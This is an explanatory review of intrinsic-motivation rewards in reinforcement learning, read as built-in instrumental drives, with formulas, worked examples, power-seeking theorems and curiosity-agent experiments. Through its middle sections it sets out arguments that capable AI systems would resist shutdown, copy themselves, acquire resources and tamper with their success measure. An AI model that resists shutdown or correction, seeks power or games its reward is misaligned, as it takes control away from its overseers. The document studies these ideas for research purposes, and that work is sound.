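# Curiosity, Information and Empowerment Rewards in Reinforcement Learning as Built-In Instrumental Drives

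## Background: rewards, instrumental goals and built-in drives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Designers usually base the reward on performance at a task, such as points scored in a video game or the distance a robot walks. Some designers also reward the program for things that no particular task requires, such as reaching a state it has not seen before, learning something, keeping many options open, or staying where events are easy to predict. Researchers call these rewards intrinsic, and rewards for the task itself extrinsic.

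Intrinsic rewards began as an engineering technique, but they are relevant to a worry about advanced AI. According to a well-known argument, almost any capable agent, whatever its goal, will seek knowledge, resources and its own continued operation, because these help with nearly everything. Some intrinsic rewards directly reward an agent for much the same things, without tying them to any further goal.

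### How reinforcement learning works

Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup, in which an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of changing its parameters.

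The objective is to maximise the expected discounted return, which counts future rewards as well as the next one:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, R_{t+1+k}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, k is the number of steps from that reward to a later one, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds about 0.35 to the return at k = 10 and almost nothing at k = 100. At γ = 0.99, it still adds about 0.37 at k = 100.

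The value function, $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$, is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. A corridor with no reward can therefore have a high value if it leads to a room with one. So reinforcement learning already lets an agent value useful states without rewarding it for reaching them.

One large family of algorithms, the policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly. In the simplest version the agent acts for a while and then, for every action it took, shifts the parameters θ of its network by a small amount:

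$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely in that state, and α is a step size. A high return makes the action more likely next time, while a return of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

### Why designers pay for exploration

Practitioners call rewards sparse when an agent rarely receives them, and sparse rewards make learning difficult. In a maze with four possible moves at each step and a single prize at the end of one exact sequence of twenty moves, an agent that moves at random finds the prize about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Every other attempt returns zero reward, so the agent learns nothing from it.

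Less extreme tasks have a milder form of the same problem. Yuan illustrates it with a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. If he plays them all evenly, he wastes most of his coins, but if he settles early on the machine that has paid best so far, he may never find a better one. Learning algorithms tend to make the second mistake, settling on a mediocre policy before they have seen much of the environment.

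An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from while the task reward is absent. Designers usually add it to the task reward, $r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta \, r_{\text{int}}$, where β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. Sometimes they train on the intrinsic reward alone.

The idea goes back to the early 1990s. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites as an early example the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity, first published in 1991. His agent received an internal reward that depended on how "boring" its surroundings were to it. The best world for such an agent was full of things that it could not yet predict but could learn to predict, which excludes pure randomness. Cruder bonuses do not exclude randomness, and agents trained on them can get stuck in front of noise. Later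 variations include a curiosity mechanism, built by the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, that pushed a robot towards the situations where it learned fastest.

In 2022 Yuan sorted most of the popular methods into two families, those that reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited and those that reward it for errors in its predictions. Salge and colleagues work with empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent's possible actions have on what it will later perceive. Unlike curiosity rewards, empowerment depends on what the agent could do next rather than on what it has experienced so far, so it still gives the agent a reason to act when there is nothing left to learn.

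The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where Richard Ryan and Edward Deci use it to mean doing something for its fun or challenge rather than for a separate result. Engineers borrowed the term for rewards that a program can compute from its own experience, without implying that the program enjoys anything.

### Means and ends

Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has because it leads to something else. A traveller who needs a boat to cross a river values it instrumentally and loses interest in it after crossing, whereas a collector who values the boat for its own sake still wants it.

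Decision theory makes this distinction exact for information. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual definition, in which the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. Suppose a prize worth 10 lies behind one of two doors, with equal odds, and the agent may open only one. Its expected winnings are 5. Learning which door hides the prize raises them to 10, so that information is worth 5. Learning only whether the wallpaper is red or blue leaves them at 5, so that information is worth nothing. Bostrom points out that information that will never affect any decision has zero value unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake.

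Suppose the agent now receives a bonus for information gain, which measures how much an observation changes its beliefs. If red and blue were equally likely beforehand, both peeks provide exactly one bit and earn the same bonus. The reward formula therefore includes knowledge as an end in itself.

### Two lists of things almost any agent would want

Steve Omohundro wrote the first well-known list of goals that advanced AI systems would share. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It claims that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

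The reasons are at their plainest in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper:

- Self-improvement. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, performs better for the whole of its future. A botched change could damage its goals for just as long, so it also has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything.
- Explicit goals and rational choice. Later versions of the system will modify themselves too, so it pays to write the present goals down clearly, as a utility function (a score for every outcome). Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever.
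- Protection of the utility function. A book-loving agent that somebody alters into a book-burner will work against everything it now values.
- Protection of the measure of success. A chess program that only wants a large number in its register of games won can simply increase the register. One that wants actual won games has reason to leave the register alone.
- Self-protection. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess.
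- Resources, and their efficient use. More space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal.

In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro explains that copying itself helps a system because losing any one copy matters less when many are running in different places.

Bostrom's shorter list has five instrumental goals. Self-preservation lets an agent keep working toward its final goals. Goal-content integrity means keeping those final goals unchanged, which matters because a future self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is more basic than self-preservation for software agents, which can copy themselves or change bodies and so need not preserve any particular copy or body. Cognitive enhancement improves an agent's decisions, and agents will tend to value many kinds of information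 for the same reason. Technological perfection gives an agent more efficient ways to turn inputs into what it wants, and resource acquisition supplies those inputs.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals raises an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those instrumental goals.

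He also qualifies this claim, because an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and acquiring and keeping knowledge takes time and storage. An agent may also discard a means it no longer needs, as the sea squirt larva does when it attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock and then digests part of its own brain.

The strength of the thesis is debatable. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's version into the claim that an AI could develop these drives and the claim that it very likely would. They accept the first because each step toward the drives makes the system better at its original goal, but the second needs further assumptions. Many humans, though intelligent, neglect their own rationality and turn down powerful careers. The theorem behind the argument for rational choice shows that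 an agent with inconsistent preferences can in principle be exploited, but people avoid being exploited repeatedly without being fully consistent. An agent might also judge it too dangerous to rewrite its goals as a utility function, because it could lose something it values.

A built-in drive is an intrinsic reward given directly for an item of this kind, so it avoids that dispute. The agent does not have to work out that knowledge is useful, because the designer already rewards it for gaining knowledge. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and people feel no such tug to file a tax return, however useful filing may be. The word fits a curiosity bonus better, since the bonus pushes the agent towards information whether or not the information is useful.

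The rewards match the lists only loosely, though. Curiosity and information gain correspond to part of Bostrom's cognitive enhancement. Empowerment has something in common with resources and technology, since all three widen what an agent can do. Rewards for predictable surroundings match no entry on either list, but self-preservation comes closest.

### Three questions for every case

Discussions of these agents often slide between claims that need separate evidence. Three questions keep them apart:

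1. Does the reward formula pay for the quantity (information, control, predictability)?
2. Does the trained policy pursue that quantity?
3. Does the policy go on pursuing it when the payment stops, or when the quantity serves no further use?

Anyone can check the first with pencil and paper, but people still get it wrong. A bonus for prediction error rewards failure to predict, though it is often thought of as a reward for learning. An agent can therefore collect it endlessly by watching a screen of random static. The second needs experiments, ideally in settings where the quantity varies independently of the things that usually accompany it.

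The third question helps determine whether the agent treats the quantity as an end. Salge and colleagues describe how evolution can favour a drive such as curiosity because it helps on average, and how the drive then persists after circumstances change and it becomes harmful. Persistence is not conclusive, however. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps checking the count because each check makes it very slightly more certain. It never stops seeking information, but it wants the information only as a means to its goal. An experimenter could distinguish it from a curious agent only by offering it information unrelated to paperclips.

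### Why paying for something does not make it the goal

The first question does not settle whether an agent rewarded for information wants information. Concluding that it does requires assuming that the agent maximises reward, which may not be true.

In the policy gradient update, the return multiplies a change to the network. The reward is not an input to the policy unless the designer adds it, and the policy need not represent it. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action that came before the reward.

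Suppose a designer trains an agent with a novelty bonus in a game where the unexplored rooms are always on the right. One policy could remember which rooms it has visited and head for the others, while another could just go right. Both collect the full bonus, so training doesn't favor the first, and the second is much simpler to learn. In a level where the unexplored rooms are on the left, the first policy would still explore, but the second would go right until it hit a wall. Training that selects for reward selects equally for any behavior that reliably accompanied reward during training.

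The novelty bonus for a room shrinks as the agent revisits it. The count or prediction model that tracks this is normally part of the training code, not the policy, so it is no longer available when training ends. A policy that sees only the current screen and has no memory cannot tell a new room from one it has already visited, and any exploring it still does follows routes that were rewarded during training.

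Good training selects for high reward, but a well-trained agent need not seek reward. The standard example is natural selection, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who want food, sex and company, and who use contraception. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy do not show otherwise. Q-learning, a classic algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, has such a guarantee, but Yuan notes that it requires the agent to visit every combination of state and action infinitely often. No agent in a large environment comes close to that.

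A trained policy may still pursue what it is rewarded for. Looking for information is sometimes the simplest way to collect an information bonus across many different environments, and varied training makes that more likely. The policy might also come to aim at the reward number itself, like the chess program that increases its own register. We can't tell from the reward formula which of these will happen.

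The argument applies only to policies shaped by earlier reward, and some agents work differently. Salge and colleagues' agent estimates how much influence it could have on its future perceptions and chooses its actions by that estimate. This influence is the agent's goal by construction, so the second question is easy to answer. The same is true of the theoretical agents that maximise knowledge by definition.

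Large language models are a harder case because they are trained on a great deal of text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning starts. They may already reason about reward, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. This could not happen early in the training of a network that starts from random parameters.

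## What each intrinsic reward pays for

The formulas that people call "curiosity" differ more than the shared name suggests. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, lists empowerment separately from knowledge-based bonuses. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, compares the main formulas and looks for behaviour that would earn each reward without achieving anything.

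### Six formulas

Below, $s$ is the agent's current state, $a$ is its action and $s'$ is the next state. $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

A novelty bonus counts visits. A common version shrinks with the square root of $n(s')$, the number of times the agent has been in the state:

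$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s')}}$$

If the nth visit to a state gives a bonus of 1/√n, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so designers often measure novelty on a compressed description of the image. Belikov points out that if the training code rescales novelty within each batch of experience, the most novel episode in the batch always scores well, so the bonus can stay high while the agent explores less and less.

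A prediction-error bonus needs a forward model $f$, which guesses the next state from the current state and the action. The agent earns the size of the mistake:

$$r = \lVert s' - f(s,a) \rVert$$

If the model gives probabilities instead of a single prediction, the same idea becomes forward surprise, $-\log_2 p(s' \mid s,a)$. Once the model is accurate, the average surprise is the entropy $H(S' \mid s,a)$, which is zero only if the outcome is certain.

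Learning progress pays for the drop in error when the model trains on what just happened:

$$r = \lVert s' - f_{\text{old}}(s,a) \rVert - \lVert s' - f_{\text{new}}(s,a) \rVert$$

This falls to zero when the model cannot improve, either because it is already right or because only noise remains.

Information gain applies to an agent that holds explicit beliefs about how its environment works, written as a probability distribution over parameters $\theta$. The reward is the distance between its beliefs before and after an observation, given its history $h$:

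$$r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h, s') \,\Vert\, p(\theta \mid h)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Belikov uses this expression to define learning progress and treats the drop in error as an approximation to it. A second identity in the same paper separates information gain from prediction error:

$$H(O \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(O \mid z, h)\big] + I(O; Z \mid h)$$

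The left side is the agent's uncertainty about its next observation $O$. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the hidden facts $Z$, and the second is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them. Prediction error rewards both terms, whereas information gain rewards only the second.

Empowerment is the difference between two entropies:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid s, A) \big]$$

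The first entropy is large when many different things can happen, and the second is large when many can still happen after the agent has chosen its action. Empowerment is the maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it depends on the state and not on the agent's policy. An agent increases it by moving somewhere better or changing its surroundings. A one-step horizon is sometimes too short. Belikov describes an environment that shows nothing until the agent has acted twice, then shows 1 if the two actions differed and 0 if they matched. Neither action alone carries any information about the result to an agent that does not remember the other, but together they carry one bit. Designers can therefore compute empowerment over sequences of actions.

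Surprise minimisation rewards the agent for reaching states that its model, fitted to the states it has already visited, finds probable:

$$r = \log_2 p_h(s')$$

The highest possible value is 0, for a state the model was certain of.

Some of these formulas are nearly opposites. Empowerment subtracts $H(S' \mid s, A)$, the noise that prediction error rewards. A novelty bonus spreads the agent's visits over many states, while surprise minimisation concentrates them on a few, so adding both would reward conflicting behaviour.

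### The convergent goals they match

| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | Nearest convergent goal | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Reaching seldom-seen states | Knowledge | The agent need not learn anything useful there |
| Prediction error | Outcomes the model gets wrong | Knowledge | Noise earns it for ever |
| Learning progress | A model that is improving | Cognitive enhancement | Progress on trivia earns as much as progress on anything else |
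| Information gain | Observations that change beliefs | Knowledge | The use of the information is irrelevant |
| Empowerment | Many outcomes the agent can reliably choose between | Resources and technology, as means of control | Every distinguishable outcome counts equally |
| Surprise minimisation | Familiar states | Self-preservation | Any stable state will do, including an inactive one |
| No common bonus | | Resources as such | |
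| No common bonus | | Keeping one's goals unchanged | |

Empowerment also gives some reason for self-preservation, because an agent that someone has switched off has only one possible outcome and so zero empowerment.

None of these rewards targets resources directly, because nothing in an agent's raw experience marks a thing as a resource. A designer can reward a robot for collecting fuel, but that is a task reward written for one environment. Belikov proposes an experiment, without reporting a result, in which the goal could arise indirectly. Every action lowers the agent's energy, and low energy makes its movements weak and erratic. Its actions then determine less of what happens, so its empowerment falls, and an agent rewarded for empowerment gains a reason to find food. If this worked, the agent would seek energy to keep control, just as Omohundro's chess robot seeks resources to play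 chess.

Rewarding an agent for keeping its goals unchanged is harder. An intrinsic reward depends on what the agent experiences, and in the usual setup the agent does not observe its own goals. Rewards also work by changing the policy, so a bonus for preserving the policy's goals would have to alter the network that contains them.

### Three rooms

Suppose an agent can spend time in three rooms and has already learned how each one works. The hub has four exits, each leading reliably to a different place. The agent's actions have no effect in the other two rooms. The dead end never changes, and the noise room shows one of four screens at random.

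| | Hub | Dead end | Noise room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step empowerment | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Forward surprise | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Information gain about how the room works | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| Count bonus after 100 visits to each room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Surprise-minimisation reward | 0 only if the agent settles on one exit | 0 | −2 bits |
| POWER | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The empowerment of the hub is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, because the agent can bring about any of four outcomes. The noise room also has four possible outcomes, but the agent can't influence which one occurs, so the two entropies cancel and the empowerment is zero. Forward surprise reverses this ranking. An agent that knows where the exits lead finds no surprise in the hub, while every new screen in the noise room has a surprise of 2 bits, which makes this a minimal example of the noisy-TV problem.

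The count bonus has a weaker version of the problem. If each screen counts as a separate state, 100 visits to the noise room amount to about 25 visits to each screen, so the bonus is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, compared with 0.1 for a single state visited 100 times. After 10,000 visits, the bonuses are 0.02 and 0.01. The noise room's attraction therefore fades under the count bonus, but not under forward surprise.

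Information gain tends to zero everywhere because the agent's beliefs stop changing. Once the agent is confident that each screen appears a quarter of the time, it learns nothing about the room from seeing another screen. But this depends on what the beliefs are about. Belikov notes that if the agent also holds beliefs about the current hidden state of the world, it gains $\ln 6$ nats, or about 2.6 bits, from every throw of a fair die, since each throw has a new unknown outcome. An agent that treated the current screen as such a hidden state would gain 2 bits per look in the noise room indefinitely. So a reward called "information gain" is not necessarily immune to noise.

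The surprise minimiser accepts the dead end, where it always predicts the next state correctly and earns the maximum reward. In the hub, it can do as well only by picking one of the four exits and staying there.

### POWER compared with empowerment

The last row of the table uses a measure from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to make the instrumental convergence thesis precise, and they began from an everyday idea of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their POWER of a state is the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of the best return available from that state:

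$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the value of the state under the best policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction in front rescales the result to a single step's reward.

Suppose every exit, every screen and the dead end in the three rooms has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay wherever an exit leads but cannot leave the dead end or the noise room. In the dead end, it gets the same reward forever, with an expected value of 0.5. In the noise room, it gets the average of four rewards, which also has an expected value of 0.5. From the hub, it goes to the place with the highest of four rewards, which has an expected value of 0.8.

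POWER and empowerment rank the same room highest, but they measure different things. Doubling the number of exits from four to eight raises empowerment from 2 bits to 3, and another doubling adds another bit. POWER rises only from 0.80 to 0.89, because an eighth option is rarely much better than the best of seven, and it can never exceed 1. Unlike empowerment, which involves no rewards, POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged.

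Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure of control than empowerment. Empowerment needs a fixed horizon, and they construct a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. They also give two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose the intermediate and final states independently in only one of them. They concede that counting whole paths instead of end states might fix this, and Belikov includes such a version, called trajectory empowerment.

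Both measures, as applied here, describe what a perfectly informed agent could do. An agent that had not learned where the hub's exits lead would have to pick one at random and would average 0.5, the same as in the dead end. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can end up in five places, two of which it can reach only by one exact action out of an astronomical number. With rewards drawn as before, it averages 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach the three easy places, and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. Learning gives it more power without changing the environment, so a drive for information and a drive for control overlap in practice despite their different formulas.

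Edouard Harris computed POWER on small grids and mazes. It was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. For a short-sighted agent, all the junctions scored about the same, but as the planning horizon grew, POWER concentrated in a few cells near the centre. Harris calculated these values from optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards, so they illustrate the definition but don't test trained agents.

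In a reply to a reader, Harris conjectured that an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would first gain POWER, reaching states that would be equally useful for making thumbtacks or pencils. It would then use that POWER up, and have none left once everything was paperclips. An agent rewarded for empowerment itself would not go on to use up its control, because doing so would reduce its reward.

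### What the theorems prove

Computing POWER for three rooms doesn't show what agents will do in general. Turner and colleagues prove general results with a swapping argument. Consider an agent that must choose between the hub and the dead end and cares only about its long-run average reward. If the dead end has the highest reward of any place, swapping its reward with that of one of the exits makes the hub the better choice. Every reward function that favours the dead end therefore has a partner that favours the hub, so reward functions favouring the dead end cannot be in the majority. Here the dead end is best in only one in five arrangements of the rewards, because there are five places to end up.

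The general results have the same form:

- If the options from one state contain a copy of the options from another, after a relabelling that swaps states in pairs, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate.
- If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent cannot otherwise reach, and the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, again at every discount rate.
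- An agent that maximises long-run average reward will, for most reward functions, avoid ending up in any one particular state if it could stay in several others instead.

The last result applies to shutdown, which designers often represent as a state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions for the maze therefore favour staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the score.

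"Most" has a technical meaning here. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, list every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many of these versions favour each side. The side with more options is favoured at least as often as the other. They prove this for optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. The environment must also contain the required copy, which randomness often rules out. The swapping argument does not apply to a choice between the noise room and the hub, because no relabelling turns the noise room's even mixture of four screens into a single exit.

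The theorems also don't imply that seeking POWER is always best. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one state can lead to three final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another can lead to only two and has a POWER of 2/3. Going to the state with less POWER is still optimal for two out of three reward functions, because the other state is a detour.

Built-in drives fit awkwardly into this framework because the theorems assume that each state has a fixed reward, whereas a novelty bonus shrinks with every visit and information gain runs out as the agent learns. Covering such a reward would require including the agent's visit counts or beliefs in the state. Surprise minimisation can be an exception for a different reason, since the theorems are about most reward functions, not all. Once its model has settled on the dead end, it behaves like one of the minority that favour staying there.

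### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in two papers that these results do not support predictions about dangerous AI. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five objections to theorems of this kind, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on three against Turner and colleagues.

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the fear is that AI systems will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money helps with most of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent can value options without pursuing them at the expense of everything else it values. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering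 humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues offer the step from shutdown avoidance to hoarding resources as a conjecture, and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. On this point, Thorstad is mainly correcting readers who take the theorems further than Turner and colleagues do.

Thorstad's deeper objection is to counting reshuffled versions of an agent's values, since an agent acts on the values it has. If it values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, it will shut down, even if many reshufflings would make it resist. Those reshufflings would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but Thorstad sees no reason to assume so. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had these values reversed.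 Designers choose rewards and training environments with some care, so the reshuffled versions are not equally likely.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some versions are likelier than others and that designers try to specify good reward functions, but they suspect that rewards which do not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to write. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs its own argument, which the theorems do not supply. Settling the matter would require evidence about what training produces, particularly since a trained policy need not pursue its reward at all.

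Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which predates both of Thorstad's papers, extends the results from optimal policies to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that a change of settings can redirect towards different outcomes. This answers the objection that real agents are never optimal. The thesis also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. It does not show that the settings designers actually choose are typical.

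Thorstad's 2024 paper also objects that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet have the structure of simple reinforcement learners and no grasp of morality. In a small demonstration in his 2026 paper, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A chat reply is weak evidence of how a system would act under strong pressure to succeed. Turner had already argued that a capable AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it, if its objective is something else.

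The most inventive objection is Thorstad's thought experiment Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this conclusion, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. We could reject it because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we give up the assumption that each state deserves its own independent reward, which the argument about shutdown also relies on. The dilemma shows that the theorem's result depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, not that agents will accept shutdown.

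Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an agent rewarded for empowerment, because its reward function is known and nobody has to count reshuffled alternatives. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that only a few aims remain convergent if one assumes little about an agent's designers: preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. The empowerment formula directly rewards the first and third, since its first term grows with the number of reachable outcomes and its second subtracts whatever chance decides. Belikov predicts that an empowerment agent could get stuck on a switch with many settings, because each setting is a distinct outcome that it controls. Dreamland would also work on such an agent, because it offers very many outcomes to control.

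## Curiosity-only agents in video games

In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the company OpenAI trained agents, mostly in video games, with a curiosity bonus as their only reward. Many of the agents scored well even though the score was not part of their reward. They also avoided dying, although the bonus did not explicitly reward survival. A closely related agent, which was also rewarded with the game's points, jumped back and forth over a deadly skull when it was not collecting points.

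### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded the agent for prediction error but changed what it had to predict. Predicting every pixel of the next image is difficult, and much of the image doesn't matter. In their example, no model can predict exactly where each leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, so an agent rewarded for pixel errors would stay curious about the leaves forever. They wanted a description of the image that kept whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, such as another driver's car, and left out the leaves.

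Three networks produce the bonus:

1. An encoder turns the image $s$ into a short list of numbers, $\phi(s)$.
2. An inverse model receives $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(s')$ and guesses which action the agent took in between. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns to record whatever gives the action away. It has no reason to record the leaves.
3. A forward model receives $\phi(s)$ and the action, and predicts $\phi(s')$.

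The bonus is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

$$r = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s') - \phi(s') \rVert^2$$

The first test was a nine-room maze in the shooting game Doom, where the game's only reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, the standard learning algorithm never found it, while the same algorithm with the curiosity bonus learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two thirds of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never did. Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score at the shorter distance, but the pixel predictor did much worse.

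In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent received no reward from the game, yet it crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, so its curiosity runs out. The agent did not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in gets no signal that there is something on the other side.

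The same experiments provide some evidence on whether agents keep exploring without the curiosity bonus. A policy trained on the first level and moved to the third without further training covered an average distance of 319. When Pathak and colleagues continued training it on the third level with the curiosity bonus, the average fell to 97.5. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass and could already predict everything before that point, so the bonus fell almost to zero and the policy slowly degenerated, which they compare to boredom. In this case, exploration continued as a habit while the policy was frozen, but declined when training continued with little reward. On the second level, which looks quite different, extra training on curiosity helped a great deal.

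### Fifty-four environments

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran the same kind of agent in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Mario, two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" (Burda et al., 2018) compared four ways of describing the image to the forward model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. A network trained to compress and reconstruct images did reasonably well but was unstable. Agents using Pathak's inverse-model features beat a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games. Surprisingly, agents using features from an untrained network with random parameters did so in 70%. Random features may work because they never change, so the forward model has a fixed target to learn. They transferred less well than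 inverse-model features to a Mario level with different colours.

The Mario agent, trained on 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong, one curious agent controlled both paddles, so it could not win or lose, and the rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues give a plausible reason why curiosity earns points. In Breakout, the player scores by bouncing a ball into a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. The longer a run of hits, the more unusual the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, so the agent scores while looking for unfamiliar patterns. Game designers also tend to put new things where they want players to go. The high scores are therefore partly a result of how games are designed. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play.

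### Hiding the end of the game

Reinforcement learning usually treats each playthrough as an episode, with an end-of-episode signal that stops the return when the game ends. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can leak information about the task. With the signal in place, every extra step alive adds to the return, since a squared prediction error is never negative. An agent could learn to survive for that reason alone, whether or not it was exploring. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. If the rewards were negative, the agent would try to end the game as quickly as possible.

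Without the signal, the return continues through "game over" into the next playthrough. If the agent can either survive and reach state $s'$ or die and go back to the starting state $s_0$, the cost of dying changes as follows:

$$\text{with the signal: } V(s') \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } V(s') - V(s_0)$$

Suppose an agent can collect bonuses worth 10 by playing on, or bonuses worth 8 by starting the game again. Dying loses the agent 10 with the end-of-episode signal, but only 2 without it. If starting again were worth more than playing on, an agent without the signal would gain by dying. Burda and colleagues describe death without the signal as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

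Dying usually gave the agents little curiosity reward, because it returned them to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. They therefore learned to stay alive. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, which is the most familiar pattern in the game.

### A television with a remote control

Agents rewarded for prediction error are drawn to randomness, which is called the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it.

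One experiment used a nine-room maze with a single reward in the farthest room. An agent without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while an agent with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs still reached the goal consistently if training lasted long enough.

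Inverse-model features did not prevent this, even though they had filtered out white noise in Doom. The agent had no influence over that noise, so the noise carried no information about the agent's actions. A channel change shows that the agent has just pressed the button, so encoding it helps the inverse model identify that action.

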